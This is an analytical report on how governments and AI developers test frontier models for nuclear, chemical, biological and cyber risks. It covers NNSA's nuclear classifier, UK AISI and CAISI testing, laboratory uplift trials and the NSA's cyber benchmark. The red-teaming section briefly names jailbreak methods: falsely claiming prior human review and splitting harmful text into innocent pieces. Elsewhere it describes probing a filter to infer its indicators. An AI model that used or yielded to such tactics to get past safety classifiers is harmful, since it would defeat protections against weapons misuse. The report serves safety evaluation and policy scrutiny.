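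It is less clear how long a typical classified test takes. In its May announcement, NIST gave the number of CAISI's evaluations, but not how long they took or how many finished before release. The White House framework asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before launch. Thirty days could be enough for a set of automatically graded questions on a system that is already running, but it is very little time for weapons experts to explore a new model by hand. The Energy Department could take longer than that to decide whether a single answer is secret.

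Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, thinks cloud computing is the answer. He said the agency could no longer accept procurement cycles of five to seven years, and that projects isolated from industry are out of date by the time they finish, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He was speaking at an Amazon event marking the company's new cloud for his agency, but he has a point. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on military networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. The security review before the swap is slower, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. A shared cloud saves testers from building a new system each time, but it does not give the experts more time or speed up the review of what they find.

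When a company replaces a model before the findings arrive, some of the work is still useful. If testers found that the old model gave dangerous help, a more capable successor probably does too, unless the developer has removed the knowledge or improved the safeguards. But a finding that the old model gave little help is almost no evidence about the new one. The questions and the answer key stay useful for longer if they remain secret, and testers can reuse them on the new model once they have a copy of it.

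## Nuclear tests by the National Nuclear Security Administration

NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-documented case of classified testing, although most of the public information is about how the work was organised and very little is about the results. The work also produced a filter that Anthropic could use to detect signs of nuclear weapons development in users' conversations with Claude.

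### Two years of red-teaming

Anthropic says its formal partnership with NNSA began in February 2024, two months before the agency's specialists started questioning Claude 3 Sonnet. The specialists were interested in nuclear weapons, which explode through a chain reaction, and radiological weapons, such as "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material without a chain reaction.

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that the company told NNSA how it had identified and reduced risks in other fields, and that NNSA adapted those methods to nuclear questions.

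The pilot was due to end in February 2025, but the tests continued. Anthropic described them as under way in March and August 2025. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it has maintained the partnership since 2024. The card does not specify which later models NNSA tested, or whether the agency tested Opus 4.6 before its release.

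Anthropic also says in the system card that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and does not publish NNSA's results. NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", which might include an overall score or a comparison between a new model and the last one. The system card includes many pages of biology results, including a trial in which 20 biologists with doctorates worked with or without the model. It doesn't report how many questions NNSA asked about nuclear weapons, how NNSA graded the answers or whether Claude ever gave useful help.

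In 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could do their own testing. If NNSA gives Anthropic only summaries, those findings can hardly have included the questions and answers, and Anthropic more likely meant lessons about how to set up such a test.

The summaries matter because Anthropic ties its safeguards to two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one if it could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic concentrates on biology and relies on partners to assess the other three. If NNSA reported that a new model scored 45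 out of 100 where the last one scored 30, Anthropic would know that the model had improved, but not whether the extra 15 points came from textbook physics or from a step that stops most bomb-makers. It would have to rely on NNSA's guidance to tell which.

### Whether the tests continue, and whether other companies have them

Later in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, Salem reported, which put the deadline in late August. The Energy Department's review of its dealings with Anthropic could have ended NNSA's tests, but it is uncertain whether it did.

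The order did not end all government testing of Anthropic's models. An official told the Associated Press in June that US intelligence agencies had worked with the company to test its Mythos model on highly secure government systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). CAISI also kept its agreement with the company. An exception for NNSA would make sense, because an agency that checks whether a model is dangerous is not relying on it for its own work. But the intelligence agencies were looking for software flaws, so their tests are not direct evidence about nuclear testing.

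In June the government told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, and the company switched both models off for everyone. The government later lifted those restrictions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. That dispute was separate from the February order, so its end does not show what happened at NNSA.

It is also unclear how many other developers have comparable tests. OpenAI's agreement with the national laboratories was meant to give about 15,000 scientists access to its models. Engadget reported that their work would include a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials. OpenAI researchers with security clearances may well notice if a model can provide too much information about weapons, but the company did not present the agreement as a test of whether its models could help someone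 build a nuclear weapon.

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* covers CAISI's newer agreements with the three companies. It says officials want to find threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse, but does not mention a nuclear test. The agreements allow for the involvement of other agencies and for classified settings, so NNSA could be testing these companies' models without any announcement. The public learned of the tests on Claude seven months after they began, because Anthropic chose to tell a reporter.

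### From red-teaming to a filter

A secret finding that a model gives dangerous help protects people only once the developer can act on it. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier that detects conversations about developing nuclear weapons, much as a spam filter detects junk email. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025.

NNSA's specialists first turned what they had learned into a list of risk indicators, which are signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is not public. In an invented example, a student's question about why power reactors need enriched uranium would look harmless, while a question about how to hide a purchase from nuclear inspectors would look worrying. The real indicators are presumably subtler, since the company needed weapons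 experts to write them.

Anthropic does not state the classification level of the list NNSA shared. The list is probably unclassified but controlled, meaning that it is not a state secret but recipients may not share it freely. Anthropic's engineers had to build the indicators into software that runs on the company's ordinary service, which would be very hard to do with classified material.

Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations in real time. To test it, they needed conversations whose correct labels they already knew. Neither side could share its real material, so the company used example prompts from NNSA to generate new ones, some worrying and some harmless. A spokesperson said there were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

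Anthropic ran these synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier based on NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the process until the results were good enough. The company then began running the classifier on a percentage of real conversations with Claude. It described the classifier as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

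Anthropic reports three figures from the tests with synthetic prompts:

- the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries;
- it flagged none of the harmless prompts by mistake;
- 96.2% of all its labels were correct, which is the "96% accuracy" in the announcement.

The classifier missed the remaining 5.2% of the weapons queries. Axios first reported these errors as harmless conversations that the classifier had marked as harmful, and later corrected the story. False alarms get in the way of students and engineers, while missed queries leave the original danger in place.

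### What a test with no false alarms can show

Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmless, but its figures imply that about 73% were harmful. All of the mistakes were missed weapons queries, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73). If the figures come from a set of about 300, it contained roughly 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones.

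Eighty prompts are enough to show that the filter does not flag everything with the word "nuclear" in it, but too few to show that false alarms are rare. Suppose the filter wrongly flags a fraction p of harmless conversations. The chance that it flags none of n harmless prompts is then (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test with no false alarms would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as the upper limit on the rate after such a test, with 95% confidence.

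For 80 prompts, the limit is 3/80, or 3.75%. The table shows what that would mean for a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, and how the limit falls as the number of test prompts increases.

| Harmless prompts tested, with none flagged | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate | Most false alarms to expect per million |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.75% | 37,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
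| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but a test with about 80 harmless prompts is too small to support Anthropic's conclusion that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions".

False alarms matter so much because real attempts to develop a weapon are rare. Suppose the filter screens a million harmless nuclear conversations and 100 harmful ones. At the reported detection rate, it would catch about 95 of the harmful ones. If it also raised 37,500 false alarms, a rate of 3.75%, only about one flagged conversation in 400 would be a real attempt. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one in 12 would be real, and a small team could review all the flagged conversations.

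The detection rate is also uncertain, because the test used about 220 harmful prompts. The true share of misses could plausibly be between 3% and 9%. Overall protection also depends on the share of Claude's traffic that the filter covers, which Anthropic has not published. If the filter ran on a tenth of all conversations, for example, it would catch fewer than a tenth of the harmful ones.

All these calculations assume that the test prompts were like a random sample of real conversations, which they were not. Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts from NNSA's examples, so many may have been close variants of one another, and a tester learns less from 80 variants of ten questions than from 80 unrelated questions. Anthropic also adjusted the classifier repeatedly. If it measured the final figures on prompts it had already used for those adjustments, the results would look better than they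 should. Anthropic does not say whether it kept some prompts back until the end to avoid this.

### What happened with real conversations

Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and that real conversations proved "more complex and surprising". The filter soon raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some conversations in which people were only discussing those events. The test had included either no such conversations or too few to affect the results.

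Anthropic corrected these errors with a second step, called hierarchical summarization, in which a system summarises several flagged conversations and reviews them together. With the extra context, the system correctly classified the conversations as harmless discussion of current affairs. This is a sensible way to handle a filter that flags too much, but the figures from the synthetic test cover only the first step, and the company gave no error rates for the two steps together.

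It did report one encouraging result. The filter flagged deliberately worrying prompts that members of Anthropic's own red team had entered as part of their routine work, without knowing that the filter was running. They therefore could not have adapted their prompts to it, but they were not trying to hide what they were doing either. Someone who really wanted a weapon would probably split the work into innocent-looking questions or pretend to be an engineer.

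Anthropic says the filter performs well on real traffic, but it has not published a detection rate for that traffic, and one would be very hard to measure. To count the harmful conversations the filter missed, someone would have to find them among the conversations it did not flag. The NNSA specialists who know which technical details matter do not have access to the conversations, and Anthropic's staff, who do have access, may not know what to look for. False alarms are easier to check, at least when the user was plainly discussing the news.

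### Whether chatbots add to nuclear risk

Some critics think the partnership addresses a danger that barely exists. Much of what American scientists had to discover to build the first atomic weapons in 1945 is now in textbooks. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within about three years, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. If people could do that from public sources, a chatbot that repeats those sources does not seem to add much.

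The Livermore experiment can also support the opposite view, because the physicists had doctorates and needed years. Anthropic's lower threshold is about people with much less training. A model could help them without revealing new physics, by finding the right papers, explaining them and correcting mistakes. A model that turned three years of work for experts into six months for recent graduates would provide a great deal of uplift. No public evidence shows that a model can do this. NNSA's results might show whether one can, but they are secret.

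A second objection is that a lack of material, rather than a lack of knowledge, stops people from building nuclear weapons. They need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely and which take large industrial plants to produce. Anthropic accepts much of this. In its March 2025 account of its national-security testing, it wrote that physical constraints, specialised equipment and human expertise remain significant barriers even as AI improves. It also judged that the models of that time did not create substantially higher risks to national security.

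The lack of materials is a strong reason to doubt that a chatbot will enable a lone user or small group to build a nuclear bomb. It is a weaker reason for a state, which may have money, uranium and a half-finished enrichment plant but too few people who know how to make the plant work. Good technical advice could save such a programme years of failed attempts, and Anthropic's higher threshold covers this kind of help. The argument is also weaker for radiological weapons, because hospitals and factories use radioactive materials much easier to obtain than plutonium.

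Critics have also questioned what the tests can prove. Anthropic has presumably never trained Claude on classified weapons data. If the model has no secrets to reveal, its failure to reveal any does not show that its safeguards work or that NNSA asked good questions.

The tests also have a purpose beyond safeguards. A model can combine published facts into a conclusion that the government keeps secret, as Zhang and Henderson pointed out in their work on born-secret information. The tests can show whether a model does this, and only people who know the secret can recognise a correct answer. If Claude fails, NNSA learns something about the limits of its reasoning at that time. If a later model succeeds on the same questions, the government gets a warning it could not have got any other way.

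In defense of the work, NNSA's Wendin Smith told Axios that there was a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Anthropic, NNSA's partner, argues that developers must keep monitoring what their models can do as the models become more capable, and that conversations about nuclear weapons are rare but have very high stakes. Neither argument depends on Claude already being able to help someone build a bomb.

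There is therefore a stronger case for testing than for believing that today's chatbots make nuclear weapons much easier to build. Regular testing is a small burden compared with the harm a missed warning could do. But because NNSA's findings are secret, the public cannot tell whether the filter blocks an ability that models already have or one that no model yet has. That uncertainty can benefit a company by making it look both powerful and responsible.

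### Secret knowledge in the hands of uncleared staff

Engineers without clearances cannot judge whether Claude's reply to a weapons question is correct, but the filter only has to detect what the user seems to be trying to do. NNSA can describe the warning signs of a weapons project without explaining how to complete one. The company can then block a reply whether or not it is correct.

The same feature prevents the filter from measuring uplift, which only NNSA's own tests can do. If the filter flagged twice as many conversations next year, Anthropic would know that more people were asking worrying questions or that the filter had become more sensitive, but not whether Claude had become more dangerous.

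NNSA also has to be careful with the labels it confirms. Suppose two synthetic prompts differ in only one technical detail, and the agency agrees that one is harmful and the other is not. An engineer who compares them learns that the detail matters. A few such pairs may be harmless, but hundreds could start to reveal what the weapons experts know. The agency can avoid this by keeping the indicators broad, but the filter will then make more mistakes with the most technical conversations.

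Users could also try to learn the indicators. If the filter visibly blocked conversations, someone could send many slightly different questions and note which ones it blocked. A filter that only alerts the company's staff reveals less, but it lets the user receive Claude's answer before staff can act.

Anthropic wants other developers to copy the approach. It offered to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The engineering may well be easy, but they would still need NNSA's permission to see the indicators, and its specialists to check the labels if they changed the filter for their own models. Anthropic describes the approach as one that developers would use in partnership with NNSA. The filter offers little protection for open-weight models, because anyone who runs a downloaded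 copy can leave it out.

If the Energy Department's review ended the partnership, Anthropic could probably continue to run the filter, since its staff built it and it doesn't need a classified computer. But Anthropic's staff could not write new indicators with the same authority. NNSA wrote the current list of indicators after testing models from 2024 that mostly answered questions. Newer models can work for hours on their own, searching papers and running calculations, and a user may need to type only a few harmless-looking instructions to start them. Someone with a clearance would have to test these newer models to find the warning signs of a weapons project in that kind of work.

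## Chemical and biological tests by government institutes and laboratories

Because most research in biology and chemistry is published, companies, non-profits and government institutes run similar tests in these fields. But a government may know which groups want chemical or biological weapons and what has delayed them. It may also employ specialists with clearances who have worked with the actual agents, and it has laboratories that can safely contain those agents. Sometimes it contributes only money and the authority to get a test done.

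The cheapest tests are sets of questions that a computer can grade. Expert red-teaming and planning studies cost more. In a planning study, people write out how they would do a task, some with a model and some without. The most expensive tests are trials in which volunteers spend days or months at a laboratory bench. Question sets measure a model's knowledge, but uplift depends on what a person can do with that knowledge.

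### Question sets

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on more than 30 models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls it the institute's first public overview. UK AISI has published detailed results from two question sets it wrote, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Human experts, most of them with doctorates, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

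In 2022, models did clearly worse than experts in biology, but they overtook the experts in early 2024. By 2025 the best model scored about 61%, which was about 60% higher than the experts in relative terms. Models were some way behind this in chemistry. On questions about why a laboratory experiment had failed, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, who scored 44%. AI models grade these answers, and UK AISI says it is still working on how to check the graders.

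Private testers have seen the same trend. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote a test of how well models solve problems in a virology laboratory. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that Claude had gone from below the level of world-class virologists to well above it on this test within a year.

CAISI has published much less. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI had been evaluating the company's models for chemical, biological and other capabilities for more than a year, but gives no scores. The best-documented result of CAISI's work in chemistry is DualChem, the benchmark Scale AI built under its research agreement with the centre. The partners announced the agreement in February 2025 and published the benchmark 20 months later.

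Experts chose DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. A chemist could use the same process to make a useful material or a harmful one, so a model can't simply refuse everything that mentions a weapon. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly. The best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not.

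Sehwag said her team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. An accuracy of 67% doesn't measure uplift, because a novice with a search engine might find many of the same answers. The score is more useful for comparing models with each other or with their successors.

The government chose the subject. It also contributed expertise on a range of risks and the ability to bring people together, while Scale had the capacity to build the test, according to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy. He said the company could do the same "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. Nothing in his account suggests that Scale's staff needed secret data.

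### Expert red-teaming

UK AISI's staff of roughly 100 includes weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some of whom came from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute says its red-teamers have got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons.

UK AISI warns that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. An expert has to read the answer and judge whether it would work. A weapons inspector may be better at this than an academic biologist, who has probably never seen a weapons programme.

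Much of the institute's published red-teaming concerns safeguards. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work for many harmful requests, and have found one in every system tested. In two tests six months apart, they attacked the biological safeguards of two unnamed systems. An expert broke the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a method that was already public, while breaking the newer system's took more than seven hours and a new method.

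UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The testers had models with some safeguards removed and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and they could read the step-by-step reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep trying to get past the safeguards.

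UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some in its software and addressed others by retraining its classifiers or changing how it enforced its policies. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques, and the attempts set off so many alerts that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

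OpenAI credits only UK AISI with this work on biology. CAISI's red-teamers looked for ways to hack ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using.

Both institutes tested Anthropic's classifiers that guard against jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic doesn't specify the subjects of the harmful requests, but it has elsewhere described these classifiers as part of its biosecurity work. The testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, or by breaking a harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic redesigned the system after one attack, because a patch would have left it vulnerable to similar attacks.

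Skill at attacking AI systems matters at least as much for this work as knowledge of weapons, and private testers also have that skill. OpenAI says other testing of its biological safeguards, internal and external, took more than 5,000 hours. The institutes' main advantage may be how much companies were willing to show them. A private firm could get the same access under a contract, but an AI company might hesitate to show its weakest points to a firm that also works for its rivals.

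### Planning studies

UK AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. People with access to a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are easy to misread. If 20 of every 100 people succeeded with only the internet, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54 of 100 succeeded with a model. If only 2 of 100 succeeded without a model, about 9 would succeed with one. Both would be real uplift, but the first would add about 34 people per 100 who could write a usable plan, and the second about 7.

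The institute also has models write protocols by themselves and scores the results from 1 to 10. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential. Staff have had selected protocols tried in a real laboratory to check the scores. An organization outside government could do the same if it had the money and a suitable laboratory.

In smaller studies, Anthropic asked its own employees and participants from the company Sepal AI to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. In March 2025, it reported that the groups with Claude seemed to do better than those with only the internet, but that even the best plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. Among biodefence experts who questioned the model themselves, some saw improved knowledge of certain steps, while others thought it made too many serious errors to get anyone through a whole attack.

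Government specialists could make the grading more reliable. An expert who knows only the published literature might reject a plan that would work, or approve one that a weapons programme tried years ago and abandoned. Governments also commission studies that others run. UK AISI paid for a cyber security trial with 157 participants, which the research organisation RAND carried out and described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

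### Laboratory trials

A good plan is of little use to someone who lacks practical laboratory skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination. Many of these skills come from practice and are hard to put into words, so researchers have started to test whether a model can replace an experienced colleague in the laboratory.

In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced what they called the first such experiment with models that handle images and sound as well as text. They planned to measure how much GPT-4o helped experts carry out a safe procedure and correct their mistakes. Los Alamos is a weapons laboratory that also does biological research. OpenAI quoted a Los Alamos manager as saying that a new group for assessing AI risks would lead the work.

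*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. They had about three days and up to two attempts to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The researchers completed this study after giving up on a version with voice and video because volunteers found it distracting. That version also repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

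Three of the five people with o1 completed the work at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had made no difference, a random split would still have put at least three of the four who succeeded in the o1 group about 26% of the time. The staff also gave hints to volunteers who were stuck, which makes the comparison less reliable. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the pilot was too small for a statistically significant result and call their findings "consistent with" uplift. Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) had made the less careful claim that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

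The collaboration therefore produced a method and some practical advice, but no usable estimate of risk. The researchers recommend testing people on a task that almost nobody can do without a model, so that there is room for improvement. They also think such trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. OpenAI had released both o3 and GPT-5 by the time the researchers published their pilot results on o1. They would prefer to run a few large trials to find exactly where models help people, then build a cheap benchmark based on those points.

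Los Alamos provided scientists, a laboratory, an ethics review and the funding, and OpenAI provided the model. None of this required secret information, and a private organisation later ran a trial 15 times as large.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-seven could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content. For eight weeks, the volunteers worked alone in four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and then produce a virus of a kind that researchers use in gene therapy. Staff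 who checked the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Trial | Result | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Completed at first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| | Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| | Product confirmed by laboratory analysis | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
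| | Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

On the main measure in the larger trial, the groups differed by one person. The results are statistically consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models raising it to 2.6 times the rate without them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

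Some results suggested a smaller benefit. People with models grew cells about six days earlier, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

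The volunteers' experience helps explain why models that beat experts on written tests helped so little. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in its last weeks. The result is a useful baseline for that generation but weak evidence about the models on sale in late 2026. Those models are much more capable, and people have had more time to learn to use them.

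UK AISI reports more worrying results from its internal studies. It says novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In the American trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. The results may differ because the tasks were different, or because the keenest volunteers in the British studies both asked more questions and worked harder. UK AISI hopes to publish more of its results, but until it gives the numbers and the study design, the American trial deserves more weight.

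The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, funded the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board, which also included national-security experts and authorised publication. Neither funder controlled the design. A critic could reasonably worry that AI companies helped to pay for the trial, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and published a great deal of detail, so outsiders can check the work much more easily than they can check UK AISI's internal studies.

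### Classified or only confidential

Most of the secrecy in these tests is unrelated to government classification. OpenAI and Anthropic showed testers unreleased safeguards and internal policies, which are company secrets. Scale has withheld the DualChem data so that developers can't train models on it. UK AISI doesn't publish the details of its high-risk tasks because someone could misuse them. Any of these organisations could show its material to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but such an agreement would not be enough for classified material.

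Some of UK AISI's work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory may also be classified. Ministers named chemical and biological weapons among the institute's priorities when they announced the partnership, according to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from ADS, the British defence industry's trade body. The defence scientists' contribution is not public. They might have written test questions from secret reports, or only advised on which subjects to cover.

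In the United States, members of TRAINS other than CAISI would presumably run any classified chemical or biological test. The May 2026 agreements do not show that any such test has taken place.

On 26 October 2026, UK AISI reported that leaving dangerous data out of training makes open-weight protein models safer, but that further training may undo this effect. On the same day, it published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild a restricted biological tool from limited published information.

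### Who decides that a model has reached a threshold

Developers decide for themselves whether a model's biological capability calls for extra safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as its first model with "High" capability in biology, a rating that triggers such safeguards. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully guide a novice to create something severely harmful, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI called the decision precautionary. UK AISI was testing the model's safeguards at the time, but OpenAI did not present the rating as a government finding. In a later post on biodefence, OpenAI gives outside testers' findings a supporting role, saying that they "help validate and inform our approach".

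In early 2025, both institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic says it drew on their analysis, its own planning studies and the opinions of biodefence experts when it chose the model's safety level. It concluded that the model still fell short of the threshold for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives detailed results for biology, but the company relies on partners for chemical and nuclear weapons. Readers can therefore examine much of the reasoning about biology but less of the reasoning about chemistry. This difference is odd because most chemistry is as open as most biology, and DualChem shows that a private firm can build a chemistry test.

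A developer doesn't need proof of danger to add safeguards as a precaution. Independent evidence matters more when a developer says its model has not reached a threshold, or wants to relax its safeguards. A company has a commercial interest in both, and a government that knows more about the threat would be well placed to challenge them.

### What a classified test could add

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a test of dangerous capabilities should measure how a model changes a credible path to harm. The tester has to know who the attacker is, what they can already do, and which obstacle the model would remove. A private tester has to guess at much of this from public cases, whereas an intelligence agency may know that a particular group has the materials and staff but has failed several times at one step.

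Suppose 30 of the 600 questions in a benchmark concern that step. If the old model got 10 of them right and a new one gets 25, the total score rises by only 2.5 percentage points. The developer would see a small improvement, but the agency would recognize that the group's main obstacle was disappearing.

Secret records could also correct errors in a test's answer key. If defence scientists know from unpublished work that a published method fails, an answer key based on public sources would still mark a model correct for recommending it, and the model would look more dangerous than it is. The records could also show that a method works even though most published experts dismiss it.

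A classified laboratory trial would add only limited information because it would have to use harmless substitutes, as the private trial did. Even a government with the right facilities could not responsibly ask beginners to make a dangerous agent, and Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their requirements for such a trial. Government specialists could still choose substitutes that more closely resemble the hardest steps, and check in a secure laboratory whether selected instructions from a model would work.

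Public sources do not show whether classified tests in biology or chemistry produce different results from unclassified ones. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model on both. In the published results, government and private testers broadly agree that models beat experts on written questions and help beginners write better plans. This agreement doesn't show whether classified results differ, since a government would have good reason to withhold a result that depended on secret knowledge of a threat.

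## The National Security Agency's classified cyber benchmark

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide whether a model is capable enough at hacking to need special attention. No published order specifies who decides this for chemistry or biology.

In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, disagreed about who should test models. Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One (2026).

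The order's benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help a novice make a nerve agent but was bad at hacking would not reach the threshold. Nuclear, chemical and biological testing depends on separate agreements between agencies and developers.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system. The Treasury Secretary leads the work with the NSA's director and the head of the cyber-defence agency CISA. They must consult officials including the president's science adviser, the director of NIST and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber security.

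Under clause (a), these officials must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". Maintenance matters because a fixed set of tasks would soon be too easy for new models. The officials must also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify a score or the skills that count. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model".

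The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials before making "such a determination", but does not need their agreement. The phrase could refer to the choice of threshold, to the finding that a particular model has reached it, or to both. The list of people to consult about designing the testing system includes the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the list for this decision does not.

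Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to its own score. Under the interpretation in a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share them. The letter also includes questions about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings.

Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the public would get the model only after the trusted partners.

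An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May and said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases, but that is true only if a company has a nearly finished model a month before it wants to share it with anyone else.

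Trusted partners get early access to a model so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix their weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. The developer and the government choose the partners together, but the order contains no criteria for the choice. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that early access could give some companies an advantage over their competitors.

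Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can release its model without the review.

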